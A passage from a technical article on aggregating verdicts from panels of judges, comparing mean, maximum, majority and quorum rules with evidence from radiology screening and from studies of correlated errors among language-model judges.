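The last table favours the mean because a failure raises every judge's score. We can instead compare two kinds of failure that raise the total of five judges' scores by the same amount. The first raises each judge's score by one standard deviation. The second raises a single judge's score by five standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, and which judge's score rises varies from failure to failure. The judges' noise is independent, and each panel flags 5% of sound items.

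| Rule | Recall, shared weak signal | Recall, strong signal to one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72% | 72% |
| Median (or majority vote) | 59% | 16% |
| Maximum (or any flag) | 39% | 99.6% |

The mean depends only on the total of the judges' scores, so its recall is the same whether the signal is shared among the judges or concentrated in one. Averaging reduces independent noise, which helps when every judge has a little evidence, but when one judge has all the evidence, averaging dilutes it with noise from the other four. With a stricter limit of 1% on false positives, the mean catches 46% of either kind of failure, while the maximum catches 14% of the shared ones and 98% of the concentrated ones.

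The likelihood ratio confirms that neither rule is best for both. If xᵢ is judge i's score, in standard deviations above the average for sound items, the ratios are:

- shared signal: e^(x₁ + … + x₅ − 2.5);
- strong signal to one unknown judge: the average of e^(5xᵢ − 12.5) over the five judges.

The first depends only on the sum of the scores, so the mean is exactly the right rule. In the second, the exponential makes the highest score dominate, so the maximum is nearly the right rule.

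The scores in this model behave like log-odds, and averaging log-odds weakens a lone warning more than averaging probabilities does. Small probabilities are roughly proportional to odds, so the mean of calibrated probabilities resembles the second formula more than the first. If one of five judges gives 90%, the mean is at least 18% however low the other four go, whereas the log-odds average has no such minimum. But with 50 judges the minimum mean is only 1.8%, and even with five, the flagged item doesn't stand out if many sound items receive moderate probabilities from every judge.

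Experiments with people show the same difference between voting and averaging. In *The wisdom of crowds for visual search*, Juni and Eckstein compared a task in which observers knew where a faint object might appear with one in which they had to search the whole image for it. Majority voting can come close to the best possible result in simple tasks of the first kind, but in the search task it was less accurate than averaging the observers' confidence. Juni explains in UC Santa Barbara's *The (Extra) Eyes Have It* that observers who happened to look straight at the object were usually very sure it was there, while the rest tended to answer that it was absent. Averaging confidence gives the observers who are sure more influence than a vote does, because a vote counts every answer equally.

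Groups can learn for themselves to follow a confident minority. In *Flexible human collective wisdom*, also by Juni and Eckstein, the researchers switched the information halfway through without telling the participants, so that following a minority was often the best rule. The groups gradually stopped following the majority and began to accept any confident minority report that the signal was present. Groups that did this more readily made more accurate decisions.

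### Specialists and generalists

Taking the maximum of the judges' scores preserves a warning that only one judge gives, but it is a crude method because the judge with the most false alarms can dominate the result. A developer who knows which judge is the specialist can do better by giving each judge its own weight.

Suppose four generalists each have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, as before. A fifth judge, a specialist, catches only 20% of failures but wrongly flags just one sound output in a thousand. The specialist flags an output and the generalists do not. The specialist's flag multiplies the odds of failure by 200, and the absence of flags from the four generalists divides them by 32. With a base rate of 1%, the probability of failure is 6%, compared with only 0.4% when a single generalist flagged an output in the earlier panel. A developer with a threshold of 5%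 should therefore act on the specialist's flag, although a majority vote would pass the output four to one. If the specialist's false positive rate were one in ten thousand, the probability of failure would be 39%.

Even these figures may be much too low, because the calculation assumes that the generalists are as likely to flag the failures that the specialist catches as any others. Suppose instead that only the specialist can recognize 20 of the 100 failures. It flags all 20, along with about 10 of the 9,900 sound outputs. The generalists each catch 74% of the other 80 failures but flag only 5% of these 20, the same share as for sound outputs, so their overall recall is still 60%. If the specialist flags an output and the generalists don't, the lack of flags from the generalists is no evidence that the output is sound, and the probability of failure is 20 in 30, or 67%.

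Both calculations use the same overall error rates, but one gives 6% and the other 67%. When a judge reports no fault, that is evidence only about the faults it could have noticed. To weight a specialist properly, a developer needs each judge's recall for each kind of failure, and estimating that takes far more labelled failures than estimating an overall figure.

### Quorum rules in medical diagnosis

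Cancer screening provides a large real-world test of these rules. Several doctors often read the same image separately, most patients are healthy, and later tests reveal many of the mistakes. (Doctors use "recall" for calling a patient back for more tests. Here it keeps its earlier meaning, the share of cancers that a reader or group flags.)

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*. They formed random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined the readings by computer, without discussion. For the quorum rules, they chose the quorum using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half, repeating this 2,500 times for each group size.

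Single radiologists had an average recall of 76.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. A group of five with a suitable quorum reached a recall of 86.1% at about the same false positive rate. With a stricter quorum, five radiologists reduced the false positive rate to 22.6% at about the same recall. Each comparison holds one rate roughly equal, as the theory requires, so the results show a real improvement in detection. Most of the gain came from the first nine radiologists. Weighting radiologists by past accuracy made the quorum rule only slightly more accurate overall.

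The gain is much smaller than it would be if the readers' errors were independent. With a plain majority vote, five independent readers with the same average rates would reach a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 21%. The real groups could have a false positive rate near 21% or a recall well above 76%, but not both. Some cancers are hard for everyone to see, and some healthy tissue looks suspicious to everyone. The exact figures may not apply to ordinary screening, because the radiologists were reading a test set and flagged a third of the healthy cases, far more than radiologists do in ordinary screening.

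Majority voting worked fairly well in this study because the average recall was above 50% and the false positive rate was below it. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that this condition is essential. The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Marshall and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes voters are equally accurate on failures and sound items. If recall is below 50%, majority voting misses more of the failures as the group grows. Its recall approaches zero, while its overall accuracy approaches the share of sound items, which is 99% when 1% of items are failures.

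Their remedy is to flag an item once a quorum of judges flags it, with the quorum set, as a share of the panel, between the false positive rate and the recall of a typical judge. With 15 independent judges that each have a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 4%, a majority vote catches 1.7% of the failures. A quorum of three, or 20% of the panel, catches 76% and flags only 2% of the sound items, so it beats a single judge on both measures. Strictly, the condition applies to large panels. With five such judges, a quorum of two (40% of the panel) is outside the range but still beats a single judge on both measures, with a recall of 37% and a false positive rate of 1.5%.

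A well-tuned judge can have low recall. Marshall and colleagues assume that each judge uses the threshold that would be best if it decided alone, which is strict when failures are rare. Suppose a judge's average scores for failures and sound items are one standard deviation apart, the base rate is 1%, and a missed failure is as bad as 19 false alarms. The best threshold for this judge alone gives a recall of 12% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. A developer who tunes five such judges separately and then takes a majority vote guards against false alarms twice, first through each judge's strict threshold and again by requiring at least three judges to flag an item.

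Other medical data suggest that majority voting reduces false alarms more dependably than it reduces misses. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, combined 13 raters' readings of 300 images of the lower spine, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality. In all 250 simulated groups of three raters, the majority vote had fewer false positives than the group's average member. The gain in recall was statistically clear only for groups of seven and nine. The paper also cites earlier studies, including some on breast and skin cancer, in which groups whose members differed greatly in skill did worse than their best member.

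Majority voting also makes the outcome depend less on who is in the group. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) found in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* that pooling five experts' decisions cut the variation in recall by 52% for breast cancer, 54% for skin cancer and 41% for fingerprint analysis. This makes it easier to predict how many false alarms a panel will raise. In their simulations, however, pooling experts who were wrong more often than right reduced accuracy as well as variation.

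Norway's breast screening programme provides evidence of how much a lone flag is worth in ordinary screening. Two radiologists read every mammogram and discuss any that either of them flags. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women. Screening found cancer in 0.62% of them.

| Radiologists who flagged | Women | Cancers found by screening | Share with cancer |
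|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14,204 | 2,327 | 16% |
| One | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |

Requiring two flags would have missed 23% of these cancers. Keeping the cases with a single flag meant discussing about 50 women without a detected cancer for each extra cancer found. That ratio is reasonable for a discussion, though it would be high for surgery. The 1.9% figure is a minimum, since the radiologists dismissed most of these cases and some of the women later developed cancer. The cancers flagged by only one radiologist were also smaller, with a median diameter of 11 mm against 14 mm, so requiring agreement would have missed mainly the less conspicuous ones.

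When an AI system reads mammograms alongside radiologists, the number of flags becomes a poor guide to whether a woman has cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women in which two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram. The radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to call back. Multiplying the share of flagged women who were called back by the share of those called back who had cancer gives the number of cancers found per 100 flagged cases.

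| Flagged by | Called back | Cancer among those called back | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

Among cases with two flags, 1.4 per 100 had cancer if both flags came from radiologists, compared with 9.7 per 100 if one came from a radiologist and the other from the AI system. A quorum rule would treat these cases the same. Cases flagged only by the AI system yielded nearly as many cancers per 100 as those flagged only by the two radiologists, even though the discussions dismissed 95% of the AI-only cases. The true figure for the AI system could be higher, because the trial had not yet followed up the women it did not call back.

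German screening data support the same conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system that warned radiologists when they had marked an examination as normal but the AI considered it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 9% of all warnings. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for discussion that the AI had tagged as normal, and only 20 of these, or 0.25%, led to a cancer diagnosis. Both groups involved disagreements between a radiologist and the AI, but the rate of cancer diagnosis was about 37 times as high when the AI was the one that considered the examination suspicious.

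## How much independent evidence does a panel of AI judges hold?

Many of the examples so far assumed that judges err independently, but the errors of language models on a panel are far from independent. In the studies below, panels of 3 to 21 judges provided about as much evidence as one to four independent judges. These figures don't distinguish between kinds of error, so even a panel with a high figure may repeatedly miss the same failures.

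### The effective number of votes

To measure how far two judges share their errors, mark each item 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if it did not, then correlate the two judges' lists. For lists of ones and zeros, this correlation is called phi:

φ = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates. Two judges who each get 30% of items wrong would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. If φ is 0.4, they are both wrong on 17%.

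The statistician Leslie Kish supplied the formula that turns this correlation into a number of votes. Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance V, and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their mean error is then (V/n)(1 + (n − 1)φ). For m independent judges it would be V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/φ and never passes it.

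| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.4 between judges, a hundred judges provide less evidence than three independent ones. This effective number of judges measures only redundancy, so two panels with the same effective number can still differ greatly in accuracy if one has more accurate judges.

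### Nine models, two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the right answer.

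| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The last row comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed about them, and recorded how often each judge confused one answer with another at each level. Simulated judges with the same error patterns then voted independently. The real panels fell 22, 14 and 8 percentage points short of the simulated ones.

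On MNLI, the nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If equally accurate judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the other items, which were right only 63.1% of the time. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and we would expect fewer than one such item if they were independent.

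Nothing Kohli tried made the judges much more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered it to 1.93. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the most similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added only 0.22.

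Some of the shared errors may come from a debatable answer key. When people disagree, nine judges can agree on a defensible answer that narrowly lost the human vote. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Comparing a panel with its best single judge is a stricter test than it looks, since a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Some panels still pass it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found that a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts did better than every one of its members, even though it held only about 2.6 effective votes. The members' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36 (0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families).

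### Do better or more varied judges help?

Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Their frontier panel was GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench test, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The table compares this panel with others on the same pairs and on 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

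| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy | Effective votes, safety | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| 3 frontier models from different companies | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| 6 frontier models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The mixed panel had the highest effective number of votes on both datasets, but it was the most accurate only on the safety pairs. On RewardBench, the most redundant panel was the most accurate. A developer who chose judges by effective number alone could add weak judges just because their errors differ from those of the other judges.

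Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation between very accurate judges. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in a test with two possible answers, and two judges otherwise err independently on 3% of items. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, close to the frontier panel's. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did this for the small models, which make so many errors that a few more bad labels hardly matter. The figure of 1.41 may therefore be too pessimistic.

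Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On many criteria, though, the human raters had different instructions from the AI judges, which could make all the AI judges look wrong in the same way.

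In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on a small scale. They had 11 language model configurations classify events by plausibility. The 30 hardest items included events that are odd but not absurd, such as a hockey player catching a ball on a soccer field. All 11 configurations misclassified five of them. A majority vote of the six better configurations was right on 48% of the 30, while the best of the six was right on 57%. People disagreed most about these items too.

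### Why the overall figure can hide shared misses

None of these results measures how often a panel misses rare failures. Kohli's judges chose between common answers, and the correlation covers every kind of mistake, not only misses. On the MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong answers reported a contradiction where there was none, which would be a false alarm for a monitor that looks for contradictions.

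When failures are rare, the overall correlation between judges' errors depends mostly on their false alarms. The five judges from the previous section each catch 60 of 100 failures and wrongly flag 495 of 9,900 sound outputs. If all five miss the same 40 failures but their false alarms are independent, the correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.07, which gives 3.9 effective votes out of five. Yet the panel catches the same 60 failures as a single judge, whatever the quorum.

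A developer who worries about misses should therefore compute the correlation on failures alone. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) did this for fact-checking. It used two sets of claims, each with 300 true claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and 300 false ones made by changing a number or a name in a true claim. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) accepted or rejected each claim without seeing any evidence.

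Zhou and Lin also measured false consensus, in which all three judges accept a false claim. They compared the observed rate with the product of the judges' separate miss rates, which is the rate expected if the judges err independently. They counted only false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had rejected, to leave out claims that might be impossible to catch.

| | Changed numbers | Changed names |
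|---|---|---|
| Correlation of misses | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| False claims counted for consensus | 214 | 286 |
| False consensus, observed | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| False consensus, if misses were independent | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| Ratio | 3.1 | 18.1 |

False consensus affected about 34 claims with changed numbers and about nine with changed names, but the ratio of observed false consensus to the rate expected from independent judges was higher for the changed names. If three judges each miss a share q of the failures, this ratio can't exceed 1/q², so it has much more room to grow when misses are rare. In a third set of claims, a single case of false consensus was enough to raise the ratio to 55. The ratio is good evidence that judges share their misses, but the observed rate of false consensus is the better guide to the harm.

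### What unanimous approval is worth

Approval by all three judges can be strong evidence against one kind of error and almost no evidence against another. In held-out tests that counted every false claim, the three judges all accepted 20.1% of the claims with changed numbers and 27.3% of the true claims. If 1% of a system's claims were false in this way, unanimous approval would lower the probability of a failure from 1% to just 0.74%. For changed names, the judges all accepted 3.5% of the false claims and 39.4% of the true ones, so unanimous approval would lower the probability from 1% to 0.09%.

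Developers often send an item for closer checking when the judges disagree. This policy can't catch false consensus, where the judges all agree on a wrong answer. Zhou and Lin compared it with several other policies. For the closer check, they gave the same three judges a trusted passage from the dataset and asked them whether the claim was consistent with it.

| Policy | Changed numbers: false claims missed | True claims rejected | Changed names: false claims missed | True claims rejected |
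|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no passages | 42.7% | 41.9% | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Reject if any judge flags | 20.1% | 72.7% | 3.5% | 60.6% |
| Passages when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 23.8% | 3.5% | 15.9% |
| Passages when the majority accepts | 0% | 41.9% | 0% | 36.1% |
| Passages for every claim | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Checking disagreements saved many true claims from rejection, but it missed exactly as many false claims as the any-flag rule, because both policies miss false claims that no judge flags. Checking the accepted claims caught all of those, but it did not recover the true claims that the majority had rejected. Giving the judges a passage for every claim was best at both keeping true claims and catching false ones, but it took about two to three times as many checks.

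These scores were perfect because the test was easy, with each passage directly contradicting the changed detail. On 190 false scientific claims, passages reduced false consensus from ten claims to none, but the judges' misses were still correlated. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted passages with the results of a simple keyword search, checking accepted claims cut the misses from 21% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims that passed from 60% to about 30%.

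Passages can even do harm when they aren't needed to find the fault. On claims that contradicted themselves, judges with passages missed 14% of the failures, while a majority vote of the judges without passages missed 1%.

### A test for deciding when to check

JuryProbe is a procedure for deciding whether a panel's approvals need checking at all. The developer runs the panel on a labelled sample of failures and starts checking every accepted claim if three conditions hold:

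- the correlation of misses is above 0.15;
- false consensus is more than 1.5 times as common as independence predicts;
- a permutation test, which shuffles each judge's misses among the failures, gives a p-value below 0.05.

Once these conditions hold, the policy checks every accepted claim, so the test can help only when it exempts a panel. It exempted the panel on the self-contradictory claims in all ten random splits of the data, which saved looking up passages for about 28% of the claims and raised the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points. Zhou and Lin built those claims as a control and did not find a natural set of claims on which the test reliably exempted the panel.

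An exemption can also become outdated. The miss rate rose to 43% when the exemption stayed in force but changed numbers replaced the self-contradictory claims. A developer has to repeat the test with new labelled failures as the kinds of failure change.

These experiments used small judges and mostly artificial errors. Half of the claims were false, so the results do not show how many false alarms a panel would raise when failures are rare. Moderately larger judges did not solve the problem. A panel of open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims, compared with ten for the small panel. Nobody has yet run the same test on frontier models.

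Another common approach is to run extra checks when the vote is close. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge computer programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. One vote can change a seven-judge majority only when the split is 4 to 3. In those cases, replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors had wider margins, so replacing one vote could not correct them.

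Shu's experiment also shows a weakness of the effective number, which did not measurably change when the test result was added to the panel. An average over all items can fail to reflect evidence that is very useful on a few. The test result alone was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the panel and 85.6% for the best way of combining the two. The test result had an advantage, though, because the full set of tests also defined the right answer.

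### When two flags mean less than one

The correlation between judges can also differ between failures and sound items, and flags from both judges can then be evidence that an item is sound. Suppose half of all items are failures, and two judges each flag 60% of failures and 40% of sound items. Both judges flag some sound items because of an odd style, so their false alarms usually coincide. The failures are mostly of two kinds, and each judge is better at recognizing a different kind, so they often flag different failures.

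| Flags | Per 100 failures | Per 100 sound items | Actual probability of failure | Probability if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 46% | 69% |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 86% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 55 | 15% | 31% |

An item with one flag is probably a failure, but an item with two flags is probably sound. No rule that adds up votes with positive weights can rank items this way, because a second flag always raises an item's total.

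Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between judges with an Ising model, which comes from physics. It gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote yes together. If the couplings are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence. If the couplings differ, the log-odds gain a term for each pair of judges, so the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other. In one three-judge example, a rule that uses every judge's exact error rates but assumes independence assigns a 96% probability to an answer whose true probability is 3%.

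They also prove that adding judges does not always help. In their construction, every judge is right more than half the time on both positive and negative items, but on a fixed share of the positive items, most of the panel gives the same wrong answer. A rule that assumes independence gets those items wrong however large the panel is. The best rule gets them right once the panel is large enough, because in this construction such lopsided votes occur only for positive items. Rare failures can't be identified this way, because a panel also approves most sound items by a wide margin.

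Balasubramanian and colleagues' method learns the couplings from the votes, without labels. They tried it on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising model with separate couplings for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

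These gains are much larger than others have found. Kohli's stable alternatives to the majority vote closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, but none modelled couplings that differ by class. Hossain and colleagues designed two filters that account for shared errors, and neither had higher overall precision than a plain majority vote across eight fact-checking datasets. How the judges depend on one another evidently matters, and a rule that works for one panel and task may not work for another.

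The Ising results are less encouraging for rare failures than they appear in the table, because the toxicity and summary tests contained about as many faulty items as sound ones. A method that learns from votes alone also cannot distinguish a failure that every judge accepts from a sound item, since both receive the same votes. Labels are needed to measure how often this happens.

### What shared errors mean for pooling

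Shared errors weaken the case for extremizing. For equally good judges, the best extremizing factor follows the same formula as the effective number of votes, so it would be about 2.2 instead of 9 for Kohli's nine judges, and 1.4 instead of 3 for the frontier panel. These figures are rough because the extremizing formula uses the correlation of the judges' log-odds within each class, which these studies did not measure.

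For approvals, silence from five judges can be weaker evidence of a sound output than silence from one. In the earlier example, all five judges miss the same 40 failures and the base rate is 1%. The probability of failure is 0.42% after one judge stays silent. If the judges were independent, a factor of 5 would apply and the probability would fall to 0.01% after all five stayed silent. It is actually 0.52%, because each extra judge's false alarms remove some sound outputs from the unflagged group, while the 40 failures all remain.

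Recalibration could correct the estimate from 0.01% to 0.52%, but it could not separate the 40 failures from the 7,660 sound outputs with the same votes. If the judges also gave probabilities, the missed failures might score slightly higher than the sound outputs, and a lower threshold could then catch some of them. If the scores look the same too, no way of combining them will help, and the developer needs evidence that the judges did not have, such as a source to check against or a test to run.

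## What happens to minority warnings in panels of language models?

Panels of language models often outvote a judge that has correctly flagged a problem. Letting a few judges veto the others recovers some of these warnings, but it also raises more false alarms. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a looser threshold for flagging problems, which could explain nearly all of it in some tests.

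### A veto by four judges out of 14

The most detailed test is Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. The 14 judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked comments on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts labelled 5,973 of the comments and found 453 invalid, either because the advice was wrong or because it referred to code that the student had not written. Most judges had a recall below 25% and a false positive rate below 4% when detecting invalid comments.

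Jain and colleagues compared a majority vote, which accepts a comment if at least eight judges approve it, with a veto by any four judges. The table adds the two extreme rules, whose results can be calculated from how often the judges were unanimous. The last two columns show what 14 independent judges would achieve if each had a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 4%.

| A comment is rejected if | Failures caught | Sound comments rejected | Failures caught, independent judges | Sound comments rejected, independent judges |
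|---|---|---|---|---|
| any judge flags it | 71–74% | up to 42% | 98% | 44% |
| at least four flag it | 30.9% | 4.5% | 48% | 0.2% |
| fewer than eight approve it | 19.2% | about 4.5% or less | 4% | almost 0% |
| all 14 flag it | 2% | – | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The veto caught about 140 of the 453 failures, 53 more than the majority vote. It also rejected about 250 sound comments, some of which the majority vote rejected too, so it added at most about five false alarms for each extra failure it caught.

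Only 36% of the comments that the veto rejected were faulty. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the project's own summary, advises treating such outputs as suspect, which is sensible given how many of the rejections were wrong.

Recall changes much less from row to row for the real panel than for the independent judges, because the real judges share their errors. Some failures were obvious enough for half the panel to notice, so the majority vote did far better than it would have if the judges were independent. But all 14 judges missed the same 26% to 29% of the failures, so no quorum can catch those.

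Lowering the quorum from four to one would catch about 190 more failures and reject up to 2,100 more sound comments, or up to about 11 for each extra failure caught. The number of additional sound comments rejected is probably lower, because the 42% in the table includes sound comments for which a judge's verdict was missing.

Jain and colleagues used the labelled data to compare different quorums, and chose four because it gave the best estimate of the overall quality of the models writing the comments. A developer without labels would not know which quorum to choose, and one who mainly wants to catch failures might prefer a lower number.

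### Counting failures without finding them

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers decide whether to switch to a new model. For that, a developer needs to know what share of the new model's comments are valid, but not which ones.

A rule can estimate the share of valid comments well while missing most of the failures, because missed failures raise the estimate and false alarms lower it. The four-judge veto wrongly accepted about 313 invalid comments and wrongly rejected about 250 valid ones. Its estimate was therefore 93.5%, close to the true share of 92.4%, even though it missed more than two thirds of the failures.

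The study measured each rule by its largest error across the six models whose comments the experts had labelled. That error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 4.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. Approving every comment would have given a largest error of 13.5 points, because 13.5% of the comments by GPT-4, the weakest of the six, were invalid.

The figures for the two voting rules depend on how the software handles missing verdicts. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. The majority rule required eight explicit approvals, so a missing verdict counted as a rejection. The rule's largest error was 14.8 points, which was worse than the error from approving everything. Matching misspelled labels and misnumbered lines reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the rule's largest error to 4.8 points.

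The veto counts only explicit rejections, so a missing verdict has the same effect as an approval. The veto's largest error was 4.4 points before the repairs and 2.8 after them. If every judge answers, a veto by four is the same as a rule that requires 11 approvals, but the two can differ greatly when answers are missing. Treating a missing verdict as an approval works well for estimating quality when 92% of comments are valid. It is riskier for an alarm, because a judge that crashes on a faulty item counts as approving it.

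To reduce the error further, Jain and colleagues estimated how reliable each judge was and corrected for it. Suppose that a share b of a model's comments are failures, and that a judge has recall r and false positive rate f. The share of comments that the judge flags should then be

a = rb + f(1 − b).

With 14 models writing comments and 14 judging them, there are 196 observed values of a and 42 unknowns (b for each writer, and r and f for each judge). The method searches for values of the unknowns that fit all the observations, with a penalty for departing from the rates found in the human labels. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the method then tends to attribute judges' leniency to good writing. Labels for one model's comments reduced the largest error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five models' comments reduced it to 1.2 points.

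Comparing the method's error of 1.2 points with the veto's 2.8 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 1.2 is the average of six errors and 2.8 is the largest of six. Each of the six errors behind the average comes from fitting the method on five of the six labelled models and testing it on the sixth. The advantage still looks real, because on the data with missing verdicts the method had a smaller error than the veto even with the least favourable choice of four or five labelled models.

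The correction also assumes that r and f stay the same for a new model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Rearranging the formula gives

b = (a − f) / (r − f).

If the four-judge veto rejects 6.5% of a new model's comments, its usual rates imply that 7.6% are failures. But if the false positive rate for this model were 5.5% instead of 4.5%, the estimate would be about 4%, and if it were 3.5%, about 11%. The estimate is this sensitive because the veto's recall is low, which makes r − f, the gap between recall and the false positive rate, small. The method also requires a lot of labelling, and the experts spent about 200 hours on the comments of five models. It estimates how many comments are faulty but does not identify them.

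### One judge against two

In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority vote missed 53 failures that at least four judges had flagged. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) examined the votes behind a panel's errors. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) checked 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a public fact-checking dataset, using evidence that human annotators had collected. Each model could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting.

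The dataset labels 150 of the claims as conflicting. A judge that reports the conflict is in effect giving a warning, and a panel that calls such a claim simply true or false has missed a failure. The majority vote did this for 28 of the 150 claims, 27 of which had readable votes from all three judges. In 14 of those 27, all three judges took the same side. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that declined to take a side. A warning was therefore outvoted in 48% of the 27 missed failures (95% confidence interval 31% to 66%).

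One claim was that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. The evidence refuted this as a general rule but also described legal and political disputes over flags in Northern Ireland. One judge reported a conflict in the evidence. The other two classified the claim as false, as did the panel, with a mean confidence of 89%.

Xu also tried a rule that blocked a one-sided verdict if even one judge reported conflict. A third rule kept the majority vote but withheld one-sided verdicts when the judges' mean confidence was below 90%. The table converts the published rates into numbers of claims.

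| Rule | One-sided verdicts | Correct | Wrong | Wrong because the evidence conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 113 | 78 | 35 | 28 |
| Conflict if any judge reports one | 87 | 67 | 20 | 15 |
| Majority vote with mean confidence of at least 90% | 82 | 65 | 17 | 16 |

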